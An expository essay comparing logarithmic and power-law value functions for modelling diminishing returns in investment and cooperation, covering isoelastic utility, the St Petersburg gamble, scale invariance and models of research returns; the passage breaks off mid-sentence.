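# Logarithmic and power-law value functions: choosing a form for diminishing returns in models of investment and cooperation

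## What do the logarithmic and power forms say about diminishing returns?

Diminishing returns means that each further unit of a resource tends to add less than the one before. A laboratory's fifth million dollars, for example, usually buys less progress than its first. Economists, game theorists and research budget planners model this with a function that converts the amount invested into the value produced. Most use either a logarithm or a power function with an exponent between zero and one. Daniel Bernoulli used the logarithm in 1738 to model the value of money to a person, and power functions have long been standard in the economics of production.

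Logarithmic and power curves both rise steeply and then flatten, so the choice between them can seem a matter of convenience. The choice comes up in work on coopetition, in which firms cooperate to create value while competing over who gets it. Pant and Yu (2025), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, ran a model of this kind with both functions and preferred the logarithm for one real case, a joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made LCD panels.

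### How much to invest

Take a firm with e units of money. It puts a units into a project, keeps the remaining e − a, and gets v(a) back from the project, so it ends up with

e − a + v(a).

The payoff in Pant and Yu's model has this core, plus a share of whatever value the firms create jointly. The slope of the value function v, written v'(a), is the marginal value, which is the extra value from one more small unit of investment. Returns diminish when marginal value falls as investment rises. A unit is worth 1 if the firm keeps it, so a firm that wants the largest total invests until marginal value falls to 1.

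Diminishing returns means only that marginal value falls as investment grows. Marginal value may start high or low, and it may fall quickly or slowly. A modeller who picks a formula fixes both the starting level and the rate of decline, often without meaning to.

### The formulas and the family they belong to

The power form is v(a) = k·a^β, with β between 0 and 1, and its marginal value is k·β·a^(β−1). The logarithmic form is v(a) = k·ln a, and its marginal value is k/a. In both forms, k is a positive scale parameter.

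Under the logarithm, then, doubling the investment halves the marginal value. Under the square root (β = 0.5), doubling the investment divides marginal value by only about 1.41, and under a^0.75 by about 1.19. The usual measure of this speed is the elasticity of marginal value, σ, the percentage fall in marginal value when investment rises by one per cent:

σ = −a·v''(a) / v'(a).

The logarithm has a σ of 1, and the power form has a σ of 1 − β, so σ is 0.25 for a^0.75. The constant k cancels out of the ratio, so scaling a value function by k does not change its σ.

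Neither formula's σ depends on how much the firm has already invested. Functions with this property make up the isoelastic family, and there is a short way to construct them. Start from a marginal value of a^(−σ), which falls by σ per cent for each one per cent of extra investment, and add it up from an investment of 1 to an investment of a. The total is

v(a) = (a^(1−σ) − 1) / (1 − σ).

At σ = 1 the formula breaks down into zero divided by zero. The marginal value is still perfectly well behaved there, since it is just 1/a, and adding up 1/a gives ln a. To see that the family runs smoothly into the logarithm, write h for 1 − σ. Because a^h equals e^(h·ln a), it has the expansion

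a^h = 1 + h·ln a + (h·ln a)²/2 + …

Subtract 1 and divide by h:

(a^h − 1)/h = ln a + h·(ln a)²/2 + …

Every term after the first contains h, so only ln a remains as h shrinks to zero. At a = 10, the left-hand side is 4.32 for h = 0.5, 2.59 for h = 0.1 and 2.33 for h = 0.01, while ln 10 is 2.30.

Without the subtraction and the division, a^h tends to 1 for every a as h approaches 0. The limit is then a flat line, and the logarithm seems unrelated to the power functions. Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, shows the connection by scaling every curve to equal 0 at an input of 1 and 1 at an input of 2. With this scaling, the curves with exponents of 0.1 and −0.1 are almost indistinguishable from the logarithm.

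The exponent of −0.1 is valid because the power family includes exponents below zero, where σ is above 1. The logarithm sits in the middle of the range rather than at its edge. Wakker illustrates the problem with overlooking negative exponents through a researcher who fits a curve to one person's answers about gambles over years of life. The person finds 19 certain years as good as an even chance of 50 years or 10, and is about as cautious on two other gambles. If the researcher allows only positive exponents, the fit improves as the exponent approaches zero, but the sum of squared errors never drops below 33.09, the figure for the logarithm. An exponent of −0.52 reduces it to 0.01. Wakker reports having seen several real attempts fail in this way.

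### What a doubling adds

The table illustrates the difference in σ by showing how much value one doubling of investment adds, with k = 1 throughout.

| Value function | From 1 to 2 | From 10 to 20 | From 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln a | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| a^0.25 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| a^0.5 | 0.41 | 1.31 | 4.14 |
| a^0.75 | 0.68 | 3.83 | 21.56 |

Only comparisons within a row mean much, because changing k can rescale any row by any factor. The logarithm adds the same amount each time the input doubles. A power function is multiplied by the same factor at each doubling, so the amount it adds keeps growing. Under the square root, for example, doubling from 100 adds ten times as much as doubling from 1.

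Returns to a^0.5 diminish per unit, even though each doubling of a adds more value than the last. Doubling a from 100 to 200 takes a hundred times as many units as doubling it from 1 to 2 and adds ten times the value, so each unit adds on average a tenth as much. Under the logarithm, the two doublings add the same value, so each unit in the larger one adds on average a hundredth as much.

### Very large investments

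Both forms grow without limit. Each increase of 1 in ln a requires the firm to multiply its investment by about 2.72, so reaching a value of 20 takes about 485 million units under ln a, compared with 400 under the square root. Any positive power of a eventually overtakes the logarithm, though this may happen only at a large investment. With k = 1 in both forms, a^0.25 is below ln a from about 4 units to about 5,500, and above it beyond that.

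The logarithm is unbounded, although it is commonly mistaken for a bounded function. To explain why some effect sizes in their experiments differ, Pant and Yu refer to "the unbounded nature of power function outputs", which suggests that logarithmic outputs are bounded. They also write of the logarithm's "bounded cooperation increase", although the function has no ceiling that could produce it. Elsewhere they correctly state that returns to the logarithm never fall to zero.

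A value function can have a ceiling even if its marginal value is always positive. For σ = 2 the isoelastic formula becomes 1 − 1/a. Its marginal value, 1/a², is positive however large the investment, but the total never reaches 1. Every isoelastic function with σ above 1 has such a ceiling, at 1/(σ − 1). Wakker shows that this can have strange consequences. A person whose utility for money follows 1 − 1/a would take two dollars for certain over an even chance of one dollar or a billion, and no increase in the billion would change that choice. A modeller who believes that total value is limited should use a function with a ceiling rather than the logarithm, which grows very slowly but without limit.

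### Very small investments

The two forms differ more sharply near zero investment. A power function is zero when investment is zero, and for β between 0 and 1 its slope there is infinite. The logarithm is undefined at zero, and ln a falls towards minus infinity as investment a approaches zero. That may suit a few cases, such as Wakker's example of people who refuse any risk of immediate death, but it makes little sense for a firm that has decided not to join a venture.

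Modellers therefore often shift the curve to get the offset logarithm, v(a) = θ·ln(1+a), where θ is the scale parameter. This function is zero at a = 0. Its marginal value is θ/(1+a), so its slope at zero is θ, which is finite. The shift also takes the function out of the isoelastic family, because its σ is now a/(1+a), which rises from 0 at a = 0 to 0.5 at one unit, 0.91 at ten and 0.99 at a hundred. The offset logarithm is close to a straight line for small investments and close to a true logarithm for large ones.

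*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) describes a software package of simulated cooperation problems for training AI agents. Its default value function is 20·ln(1+a), with a^0.75 as the alternative. The paper wrongly states that the marginal value of both goes to infinity as a falls to zero, and infers that each actor's own best level of cooperation must be above zero. That inference holds for the power function, under which some investment is always worthwhile, but the slope of 20·ln(1+a) at zero is 20. In the firm's choice above, where a unit costs 1, a slope of 20 is more than enough for the firm to invest, so the conclusion survives at the default setting. But the package accepts any positive coefficient θ in place of 20. At θ = 0.8 even the first small investment would return less than it cost, and a firm acting alone would invest nothing.

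With these numbers, a firm would hardly notice that the slope of a^0.75 is infinite at zero. That slope exceeds 20, the slope of 20·ln(1+a) at zero, only when investment is below about two millionths of a unit. From there up to roughly 78 units, 20·ln(1+a) is the steeper of the two.

### Scale and units

Pant and Yu multiply the logarithm by 20 but leave the power function unscaled (k = 1). At ten units of investment, the logarithm gives a value of 48.0 and the power function gives 5.6. Any comparison between them therefore mixes a difference in shape with a large difference in scale. The scale parameter alone can greatly change how much the firm invests. Under θ·ln(1+a), the firm invests θ − 1, which is 19 units when θ is 20 and 4 units when θ is 5.

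Scale also depends on the unit of measurement. If investment and value are both in millions of dollars and v(a) = a^0.75, an investment of 16 yields 8, or 8 million dollars. In thousands of dollars, the same investment is 16,000 and yields about 1,423, or 1.4 million dollars. Choosing a new k for the power form restores the old predictions exactly. The plain logarithm is even easier to handle, because multiplying a by 1,000 only adds the constant ln 1,000 to every value and leaves the differences in value between investments unchanged.

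The shape of θ·ln(1 + a) depends on the units of a, and changing θ cannot correct this because θ only scales the curve. If a is in millions of dollars, a second investment of $5 million adds 34 per cent as much value as the first $5 million. If a is in thousands, it adds 8 per cent as much, and if a is in billions, it adds 99.5 per cent, which means almost no diminishing returns. It is safer to write the function as θ·ln(1 + a/c), where c is the investment at which marginal value has fallen to half its starting level. The value of c is then a claim about the project that one can assess.

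The same problem arises when statisticians take logarithms of measured outcomes. *Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) examines the use of log(1+Y) for outcomes, such as earnings, that can be zero. If a treatment changes how many people have a zero outcome, the choice of unit can make the estimated average effect any size, because the unit determines how much a change from zero to a positive amount counts. The paper also recomputes published results that rely on a transformation similar to log(1+Y). In half of the papers, multiplying the outcome by 100, as when switching from dollars to cents, changed the estimate by more than 100%. Results with log(1+Y) were similar. *Rightly Transforming Right-Skewed Data* (To, 2023) proves that, for regressions, logarithms and power functions are the only transformations whose conclusions do not depend on the unit.

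### What kind of number is value?

How much of this matters depends on what v measures. If v measures output, such as panels made or papers published, then zero means no output, doubling v means doubling output, and k is an empirical quantity. The same holds if v measures money, and the firm can then also subtract its costs. Wakker excludes production functions from his analysis because doubling a firm's output is a real change.

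Utility is a number that represents a person's preferences. In the standard theory of choice under risk, multiplying someone's utility by a positive constant or adding a constant to it changes none of their choices. Economists call such a scale cardinal. Only the curvature has meaning, and σ captures it. Moving from the power form to the logarithm requires subtracting a constant, 1/h, that grows without bound as h shrinks toward zero. Subtracting it from utility changes no choices. Subtracting it from output would mean taking away an ever larger number of panels, so for output only the marginal values converge, not the totals.

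Ordinal value is looser still, because only the ranking of outcomes has meaning. A ranking is enough to describe how a single person chooses among outcomes that are certain. Any increasing function of an ordinal value function gives the same ranking. Since the exponential of ln a is a, logarithmic returns and constant returns describe the same preferences, and the question of whether returns diminish has no answer. Mandler (2006), in *Cardinality versus Ordinality*, places the assumption that utility is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, between the ordinal and the cardinal. Choosing between a logarithm and a power requires more than concavity, because σ keeps its value only under the changes that a cardinal scale allows.

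The firm's choice shows how one formula can involve different kinds of value. The firm only needs to rank its totals, e − a + v(a), but each total combines v(a) with a cost in money, so v(a) must be in money too. Pant and Yu also add a weighted part of the partner's payoff to each firm's own. Both firms' payoffs must then be in a common unit, and θ and k cannot be chosen just for convenience.

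## What assumptions single out one form over the other?

Daniel Bernoulli gave the oldest argument for the logarithm in 1738, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (English translation 1954). Bernoulli assumed that a very small gain in money adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. If x is wealth, dx the small gain and b a constant, the added utility is

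dy = b·dx/x.

Adding up these gains from a starting wealth w to a final wealth x gives y = b·ln(x/w).

Bernoulli supported the assumption by comparing two people. One has a fortune of 100,000 ducats and an income of 5,000 ducats a year, and the other has the same numbers of half-ducats. Bernoulli argued that a ducat means to the richer person exactly what a half-ducat means to the poorer one, so a gain of one ducat is worth twice as much to the poorer. The two would plausibly make the same choices, with one counting in ducats and the other in half-ducats. But they would also make the same choices if utility were the square root of wealth, and then a ducat would add 1.41 times as much utility for the richer person as a half-ducat adds for the poorer. The comparison therefore supports only the weaker assumption that choices stay the same when wealth and stakes are scaled together, which does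 not single out the logarithm.

Bernoulli also counted earning power as wealth. A beggar who collects ten ducats a year would hardly accept fifty to give up begging for good, so even the beggar has some wealth. On this definition nobody alive has zero wealth, so it does not matter that the logarithm falls to minus infinity at zero. But a firm's investment in a project can easily be zero.

The mathematician Gabriel Cramer had proposed a power function ten years earlier, in a letter that Bernoulli's paper quotes. Cramer supposed that the satisfaction from money grows as its square root, so that 40 million ducats give twice as much satisfaction as 10 million. He offered the square root only as an example and stated no assumption that implies it.

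### The St Petersburg gamble

Both proposals answered a puzzle that Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas had posed. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is one ducat if the first head comes on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The chance that the game ends on toss n is 1/2^n and the prize is then 2^(n−1) ducats, so every possible toss adds half a ducat to the average winnings. The average is therefore infinite, yet Nicolas thought any fairly reasonable person would gladly accept twenty ducats in exchange for the chance to play.

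With Cramer's square root, the expected value of the prize is

½·√1 + ¼·√2 + ⅛·√4 + … = 1/(2 − √2) ≈ 1.71.

Each term is about 0.71 times the one before, so the total is finite, at about 1.71. The gamble is therefore worth about 2.9 ducats, the amount whose square root is 1.71.

Bernoulli took the logarithm of the player's total wealth rather than of the prize, so the gamble's value depends on how rich the player is. For a player with nothing, the expected logarithm is ln 2 and the gamble is worth two ducats. By Bernoulli's figures, it is worth about three to someone with 10 ducats, four to someone with 100 and six to someone with 1,000. Applying the square root to total wealth instead gives somewhat higher values. For a player with 100 ducats, the gamble is worth 5.4 ducats under the square root and 4.4 under the logarithm.

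The gamble does little to separate the two forms. Under a power function a^β, the expected value of the prize is 1/(2 − 2^β), which is finite for every β below 1. Even a^0.95, which is almost a straight line, makes the gamble worth only about 17 ducats. Cramer also showed that a ceiling on the value of money keeps the gamble's value finite without any gradual decline in returns. If a person values money in proportion to its amount up to 2^24 ducats (about 17 million), and values any larger prize the same as 2^24 ducats, the gamble is worth 13 ducats.

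### Menger's objection

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that faster-growing prizes make the expected value infinite again. With the square root, a prize of 4^n ducats is enough. Its value is 2^n and its chance is 1/2^n, so every toss adds 1 to the expected value. The logarithm requires a more extreme gamble, in which a player with wealth w ends up with w·e^(2^n). By the tenth toss, the prize in the first gamble is about a million ducats, while the second gamble multiplies the player's wealth by a number with 445 digits.

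*Menger 1934 revisited* (Peters, 2011) quotes Kenneth Arrow's general version of the argument. If a value function grows without limit, then for every n there is a prize with value 2^n, and some gamble on those prizes has infinite expected value. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) points out that a person with logarithmic utility should prefer even a tiny fraction of such a gamble to any fixed sum.

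Peters argues that Menger erred by leaving out the price of a ticket. Bernoulli's method subtracts the utility lost in buying the ticket before adding the utility of the prize. Under this method, a player who pays their entire wealth loses infinite utility, so they should never pay that much. The modern method considers only the player's final wealth, after the price and prize. Peters calculates that a player using it should accept any price below about 7.4 times their wealth, although at prices just under that limit the player has an even chance of ending up almost penniless. Peters agrees that real people would be ill-advised to take this literally, which leaves most of Menger's objection standing. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, rejects the claim that Menger was in error, and Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, regards the proposed solutions as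 disguised attempts to justify a bounded utility function.

Menger's objection applies to the logarithm and to every power function with a positive exponent, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. No isoelastic function is bounded both above and below. Those with σ above 1 have a ceiling, which seems to count in their favour, but they fall without limit as wealth approaches zero. A gamble that could leave the player with ever smaller amounts of wealth can then have an expected utility of minus infinity.

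How much it matters that both functions are unbounded depends on the model's purpose. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites Richard Jeffrey's complaint that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because no bank has unlimited funds. It also gives Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson's reply that any non-zero chance that the offer is genuine makes the expected utility infinite. The reply has force against a general theory of rational choice, but not against a model of a firm with e units to invest, because neither a^β nor θ·ln(1+a) can exceed its value at e.

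### When ratios add value and when they multiply it

A cleaner way to separate the forms is to ask what happens when investment grows by a given ratio. Suppose that multiplying investment by t always adds the same value, D(t), whatever the starting level:

v(ta) − v(a) = D(t).

Differentiating with respect to a gives t·v'(ta) = v'(a). At a = 1 this becomes v'(t) = v'(1)/t, which is Bernoulli's assumption again. Integrating gives v(t) = v(1) + v'(1)·ln t, so the function must be a logarithm.

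Now suppose that multiplying investment by t always multiplies value by the same factor, M(t):

v(ta) = M(t)·v(a).

Differentiating with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives a·v'(a) = β·v(a), where β = M'(1). The only solutions are v(a) = k·a^β, so one per cent more investment always produces about β per cent more value.

When the value function v measures output, a modeller can check which form fits better. If each tenfold increase in a laboratory's budget adds 30 papers a year, returns are logarithmic. If each tenfold increase doubles the number of papers, returns follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.30.

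*Fact Sheet Research on Bayesian Decision Theory* (2014) derives Bernoulli's logarithm from assumptions about perceived changes. The perceived size of a change from x to y must stay the same if the unit of measurement changes, and a change made in two steps must seem as large as the same change made in one. If the sizes of successive steps add up, these conditions lead to the logarithm. The requirement about units is mainly what singles out the logarithm, and it is stronger than it looks. It rules out the square root because switching from dollars to cents would make every change in utility ten times as large, even though the changes would keep their order and relative sizes, so no choice would be affected.

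Experiments on sensation have the same difficulty. The psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to match the intensity of one sensation to another, or to a number, and found that a power function related the matched quantities. Sinn (1985) explains that this does not show that sensation itself follows a power function, because logarithmic sensations can produce the same matches. A person matching two sensations sets y = x^(p/q) whether the sensations grow as p·ln x and q·ln y or as x^p and y^q.

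### Scale invariance

One can ask whether a person's choices stay the same when all the stakes grow in proportion, even though a doubling of utility has no meaning. If they do, someone who finds 225 ducats as good as an even chance of 100 or 400 will also find 2,250 as good as an even chance of 1,000 or 4,000. A person with square-root utility makes these choices. A person with logarithmic utility is just as consistent, but finds 200 and 2,000 ducats as good as the two gambles.

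Because the unit and the zero of a cardinal scale are arbitrary, choices are independent of the size of the stakes if

v(ta) = M(t)·v(a) + D(t).

Differentiate once with respect to a, and then again:

t·v'(ta) = M(t)·v'(a)

t²·v''(ta) = M(t)·v''(a)

Dividing the second line by the first removes M(t). Multiplying the result by −a gives σ(ta) = σ(a), so σ is the same at every scale. The utility functions with constant σ are exactly the isoelastic family, which includes the logarithm. *Statistical Games* (2024) proves the result in both directions for twice-differentiable utility functions, and Wakker uses it as the test of whether the family is appropriate.

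Scale invariance therefore leaves σ open, and something else has to determine it. One possibility is a choice about doubling. Suppose a person has an even chance of winning 10 or 100 ducats and can double one of the two prizes. Someone with logarithmic utility is indifferent between them. Someone with square-root utility doubles the 100, and someone with σ above 1 doubles the 10.

The value at zero can also decide between the forms. Wakker notes that requiring finite utility at zero rules out negative powers, and the logarithm as well. This seems the best argument from principle for using a power function in a model of investment. If investing nothing produces nothing and the project has no natural scale, v(a) = k·a^β is the only remaining form. The offset logarithm, ln(1+a), is also zero at zero, but it is not scale-invariant. Under it, an even chance of 1 or 4 is worth 2.16, while an even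 chance of 100 or 400 is worth 200.25, not the 216 that scale invariance would require.

A form of scale invariance also leads to a power function in prospect theory. In this theory of risky choice, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually their current position, which has a value of zero. Losses count for more than equal gains (loss aversion), and people weight probabilities unevenly. The theory's version of scale invariance is preference homogeneity, which means that multiplying every outcome of a gamble by some factor multiplies the certain amount that a person finds equally good by the same factor. *A note on the utility function under prospect theory* (al-Nowaihi, Bradley and Dhami, 2008) shows that preference homogeneity and loss aversion together are equivalent to a power function with the same exponent for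 gains and losses, and the same weighting of probabilities for both. Tversky and Kahneman had appealed to homogeneity in 1992 without giving a formal proof. According to *The utility function under Prospect Theory* (al-Nowaihi, Bradley and Dhami, 2010), they had also missed a restriction that removes one of the theory's free parameters.

The exponents for gains and losses must match because otherwise multiplying all the stakes by the same factor can reverse a choice. Suppose that a gain of x has a value of x^0.5 and a loss of x has a value of −1.5·x^0.8. Without probability weighting, a person would accept an even chance of winning 4 or losing 1, because the values are 2 and −1.5. With stakes a hundred times larger, the values are 20 and about −60, so the person would refuse.

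### Power functions in production

Economists often describe output with the Cobb–Douglas function, named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who applied it to American manufacturing in 1928. If L is labour, K is capital and A is a constant, output is

Y = A·L^(1−β)·K^β.

Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, as one would expect if a firm could build a second factory identical to the first. Doubling only capital, K, multiplies output by 2^β, which is less than 2. With labour fixed, output is a constant times K^β, and returns diminish because the same number of people work with more and more capital.

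The function also implies that capital's share of income is constant if firms pay for each unit of capital what the last unit adds to output. Capital then earns K·(∂Y/∂K) = β·Y, so its share is β however much capital there is. A share that stays roughly steady as capital accumulates is therefore evidence for a single exponent.

None of this carries over to utility, because any function that ranks bundles of goods in the same order represents the same preferences, whereas a production function must also give the factory's actual output. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) restates Trockel's 1989 result that if a person's ranking of bundles never changes when the quantity of each good is multiplied by its own factor, then under mild conditions the person has Cobb–Douglas preferences. The exponents in such preferences describe only how the person trades one good against another. For example,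 x·y, (xy)^(1/3) and ln x + ln y all rank bundles with positive amounts of both goods identically, although doubling both goods multiplies x·y by 4 and (xy)^(1/3) by 1.59. *Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies* (2026) replaces the logarithmic function with (xy)^(1/3) where its assumptions require a function defined at zero, and it states that the numerical differences in utility it reports have no meaning beyond the ranking.

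### Where scale invariance fails

These arguments depend heavily on scale invariance, which often fails in practice. One reason is that people need a minimum to live on. Wakker describes Stone–Geary utility functions, which replace x with x − s, where s is the consumption needed to survive. If s is 50 and utility is ln(x − 50), an even chance of 100 or 400 is worth about 182. If both prizes are ten times as large, the gamble is worth about 1,987, which is more than ten times as much. Here σ is x/(x − s), so it is 2 at 100 and only 1.05 at 1,000. A researcher who observed only poor people would find a much higher σ than one who observed only rich people, even if everyone had the same utility function.

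Fixed costs cause a larger departure, because returns no longer diminish from the start. Bernoulli noted that a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom may value that gain more than a poorer man would, but he set such cases aside as "exceedingly rare exceptions". They are common in industry, where a factory may produce nothing until the firm has paid for the building and the machines. Suppose that a project yields nothing up to a fixed cost F and 20·√(a − F) beyond it. If each unit of investment costs 1, the best positive investment is 100 + F, which leaves a profit of 100 − F. The firm therefore invests 190 units if F is 90 and nothing if F is 110. Neither a plain power function nor the offset logarithm produces a jump like this.

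Some projects also have a natural unit, such as the number of customers in a market. *Linear fractional relative risk aversion* (2025) studies utility functions whose σ can vary with scale. One of them has σ = 1 + αa and marginal value proportional to e^(−αa)/a. This function is the logarithm when α is zero. When α is positive, 1/α is a natural unit, the level of a at which σ reaches 2. The function behaves like a logarithm when a is far below 1/α, and further investment adds almost nothing once a is far above it.

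Even where scale invariance holds, it holds only for a particular choice of zero. Wakker considers a person who would exchange an even chance of 200 or 400 for 299, one less than the average, which corresponds to a σ of 0.06. If the same person has 100,000 in the bank and the researcher adds that sum to every outcome, the same choice corresponds to a σ of 20. Similarly, the investment variable in a model of a joint venture could start from zero when the venture begins or include what the partners had already spent on the technology.

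## What processes make returns logarithmic, and what processes make them follow a power?

The arguments so far place conditions on the value function itself. A modeller can also derive the function from how a project turns resources into results. This often determines σ, which scale invariance leaves unspecified.

### Solving the easiest problems first

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an argument of this kind for research fields and other areas with many separate problems, such as lobbying for a range of policy changes. Each problem has a difficulty, the amount of work needed to solve it, and a benefit. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulties are spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are neither more nor less beneficial on average, and that no single benefit is far larger than the others.

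Suppose 20 problems each take between 1 and 10 units of resources to solve, another 20 take between 10 and 100, and another 20 take between 100 and 1,000. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each group takes about ten times as many resources as the one before and yields about the same benefit. Every tenfold increase in total resources then adds the same value, so returns are logarithmic.

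Cotton-Barratt's numerical example has 100 problems with equal benefits. The easiest costs 1 unit and each of the others costs 5 per cent more than the one before it, so the hardest costs about 125. Cotton-Barratt puts the total cost at 2,484 units, but that is the sum for 99 problems, and all 100 cost about 2,610. The cost of the first n problems is

R = 1 + 1.05 + … + 1.05^(n−1) = 20·(1.05^n − 1),

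and solving for n gives

n = 20.5·ln(1 + R/20).

This is the offset logarithm θ·ln(1 + a/c) with c = 20, which is the cost of the easiest problem divided by 0.05, the proportional increase in cost from one problem to the next. The process therefore determines the natural unit c. Writing ln(1 + a) instead sets c to 1, so the unit depends on the choice of currency.

Cotton-Barratt warns that a plain logarithm can be a poor approximation at the beginning and end of a field. In the example, doubling resources from 20 to 40 units solves about 8 more problems, while doubling them from 1,000 to 2,000 solves 14. At 2,610 units no problems are left, but a logarithm would still predict another 14 solutions from the next doubling.

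Researchers may not know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also considers two other rules for choosing problems. Under the first, researchers know everything about the problems and start with those that have the highest ratio of benefit to cost. If benefits vary much less than costs, these ratios also spread over several orders of magnitude, and returns are again roughly logarithmic over a middle range. Under the second, researchers know nothing about the problems and divide their resources equally among all the unsolved ones.

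Equal division is much slower at first than taking the easiest problems first. In the example, researchers solve nothing until each of the 100 problems has received 1 unit. After 200 units, they have solved 16 problems instead of 49. Returns then diminish more slowly than logarithmic returns. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, marginal value falls by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 for a logarithm, because researchers divide the same resources among fewer and fewer unsolved problems. With 200 problems instead of 100, the factor is 1.9.

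Cotton-Barratt doubts that this distortion matters much in practice, because work in a field usually raises new questions, so the list of problems does not run out. This is plausible, but the argument for logarithmic returns also assumes a fixed list. If solving problems regularly uncovers new easy ones, returns diminish more slowly than a logarithm implies.

### Fields with more hard problems, or fewer

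The argument depends most on the assumption that each order of magnitude of difficulty contains equally many problems. More generally, suppose the density of problems with difficulty d is proportional to d^(δ−1). Each order of magnitude then contains 10^δ times as many problems as the one below it, and Cotton-Barratt assumes δ = 0.

Suppose that all problems have the same benefit and that researchers have solved every problem up to difficulty D. Their total spending is the sum of the difficulties, which means integrating d × d^(δ−1) = d^δ up to D. For δ above −1, and once D is far above the difficulty of the easiest problem, this gives

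R ∝ D^(1+δ).

The next problem costs D units, so marginal value is proportional to 1/D, and therefore to R^(−1/(1+δ)). The elasticity of marginal value is

σ = 1/(1+δ).

A single process thus produces the isoelastic family, and δ determines which member applies. Returns follow the power R^(δ/(1+δ)) when δ is positive, are logarithmic when δ is zero, and approach a ceiling when δ is between −1 and 0.

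| Problems in each tenfold band of difficulty, compared with the band below | δ | σ | Returns to resources R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many | −0.30 | 1.43 | Approach a ceiling |
| The same number | 0 | 1 | ln R |
| Twice as many | 0.30 | 0.77 | R^0.23 |
| Ten times as many | 1 | 0.50 | R^0.50 |
| A thousand times as many | 3 | 0.25 | R^0.75 |

The first row shows the ceiling. If the bands contain 40, 20, 10 problems and so on, researchers can never solve more than 80. Below δ = −1, hard problems are so rare that a finite budget would be enough to solve every problem in the field. The exponent in the last row, 0.75, is the one Pant and Yu use for their power function. To justify it this way, a modeller would have to assume that each band contains a thousand times as many problems as the one below, which seems unrealistic for a research programme.

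*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, derives the same family for a funder who pays for the most cost-effective opportunities first. It assumes that the density of dollars the funder can spend at a benefit per dollar of q is proportional to q^p, with p below −1. Then σ = 1/(−p−1). Returns are logarithmic at p = −2, where a funder who accepts a tenfold drop in cost-effectiveness can spend ten times as much in total. The post reports that in 2021 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used a σ of 0.375 for its returns to funding the charity evaluator GiveWell. On this model, the same tenfold drop would allow about 460 times as much spending.

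In the comments, Cotton-Barratt first thought the two models assumed different distributions. The post's author replied that the 100-problem example has an inverse-square density of spending (p = −2), and Cotton-Barratt agreed. The two results match in general if p = −2 − δ. Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards an even spread over orders of magnitude for the difficulty of research breakthroughs. A steeper distribution might be right for funding opportunities, because a funder who advertises can find a lot of mediocre research to fund.

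### One problem of unknown difficulty

A joint venture often resembles a single hard problem more than a field. In another essay in the same series, Cotton-Barratt considers a problem that yields nothing until spending reaches the level needed to solve it. The return is a single step, but a planner who does not know how difficult the problem is has to work with the chance of success.

If the planner thinks the difficulty is somewhere between x and y, and spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

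ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

If a planner knows only that a project will cost between $1 million and $1 billion, each tenfold increase in the budget adds about 33 percentage points to the chance of success. The planner's expected returns are therefore logarithmic within this range. They are no longer logarithmic if the planner knows more about the project. For example, the project may include 1,000 units of routine work, so that smaller budgets achieve nothing and success may be quite likely just above 1,000. Or there may be a slow but reliable method that requires 100,000 units, which makes success much more likely once the budget reaches that amount.

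Cotton-Barratt compares the even spread with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the difficulty exceeds z is (x/z)^α. A lower tail index α makes extreme difficulties more likely. After z units without success, the chance that one more unit solves the problem is α/z under the Pareto distribution and 1/(z·ln(y/z)) under the even spread. Cotton-Barratt calls these two chances broadly in line because both contain 1/z.

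But these chances apply to someone who has already spent z and failed. For a planner choosing a budget at the start, the chance of success under the Pareto distribution is 1 − (x/z)^α, which has a σ of 1 + α. With α = 1, a budget ten times the minimum has a 90 per cent chance of success, compared with a third for the even spread from $1 million to $1 billion, so a planner would choose very different budgets under the two beliefs.

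### Keeping the best of many designs

Some projects need only one success. A firm may test n designs for a panel, say, and manufacture the best. Let P(x) be the chance that a single design has a quality above x. On average n·P(x) designs exceed x, so the best one should lie roughly where this number is 1:

P(x) = 1/n.

Jones (2022) proves a precise version of this rule in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. If quality varies continuously and the draws are independent, n times P(best quality so far) approaches a random variable with a mean of 1 as the number of draws n grows, whatever the distribution of quality.

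The shape of the upper tail then determines the returns. If the tail is exponential, with P(x) = e^(−x/s), the best quality is about s·ln n. If it is Pareto, with P(x) = x^(−α), the best quality grows as n^(1/α). The tail index α must be above 1, because otherwise returns to further designs do not diminish and the expected quality of the best one is infinite. If quality is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected best is 1 − 1/(n+1), which is the isoelastic function with σ = 2 shifted by one unit.

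| Distribution of quality | Expected best of 1 | Of 10 | Of 100 | Of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 |
| Pareto, minimum 1 and α = 2 | 2 | 5.68 | 17.7 | 56.1 |

The exponential row soon gains about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in designs, while the Pareto row is multiplied by about 3.2. The gains in the normal row shrink with each tenfold increase. Jones shows that the maximum of n normal draws grows only as the square root of ln n, so a logarithm would overstate the returns to searching among normally distributed designs.

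Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, offers a way to see why the exponential and Pareto tails lead to the two standard forms. Any of the first n designs is equally likely to be the best, so the nth design sets a new record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records is

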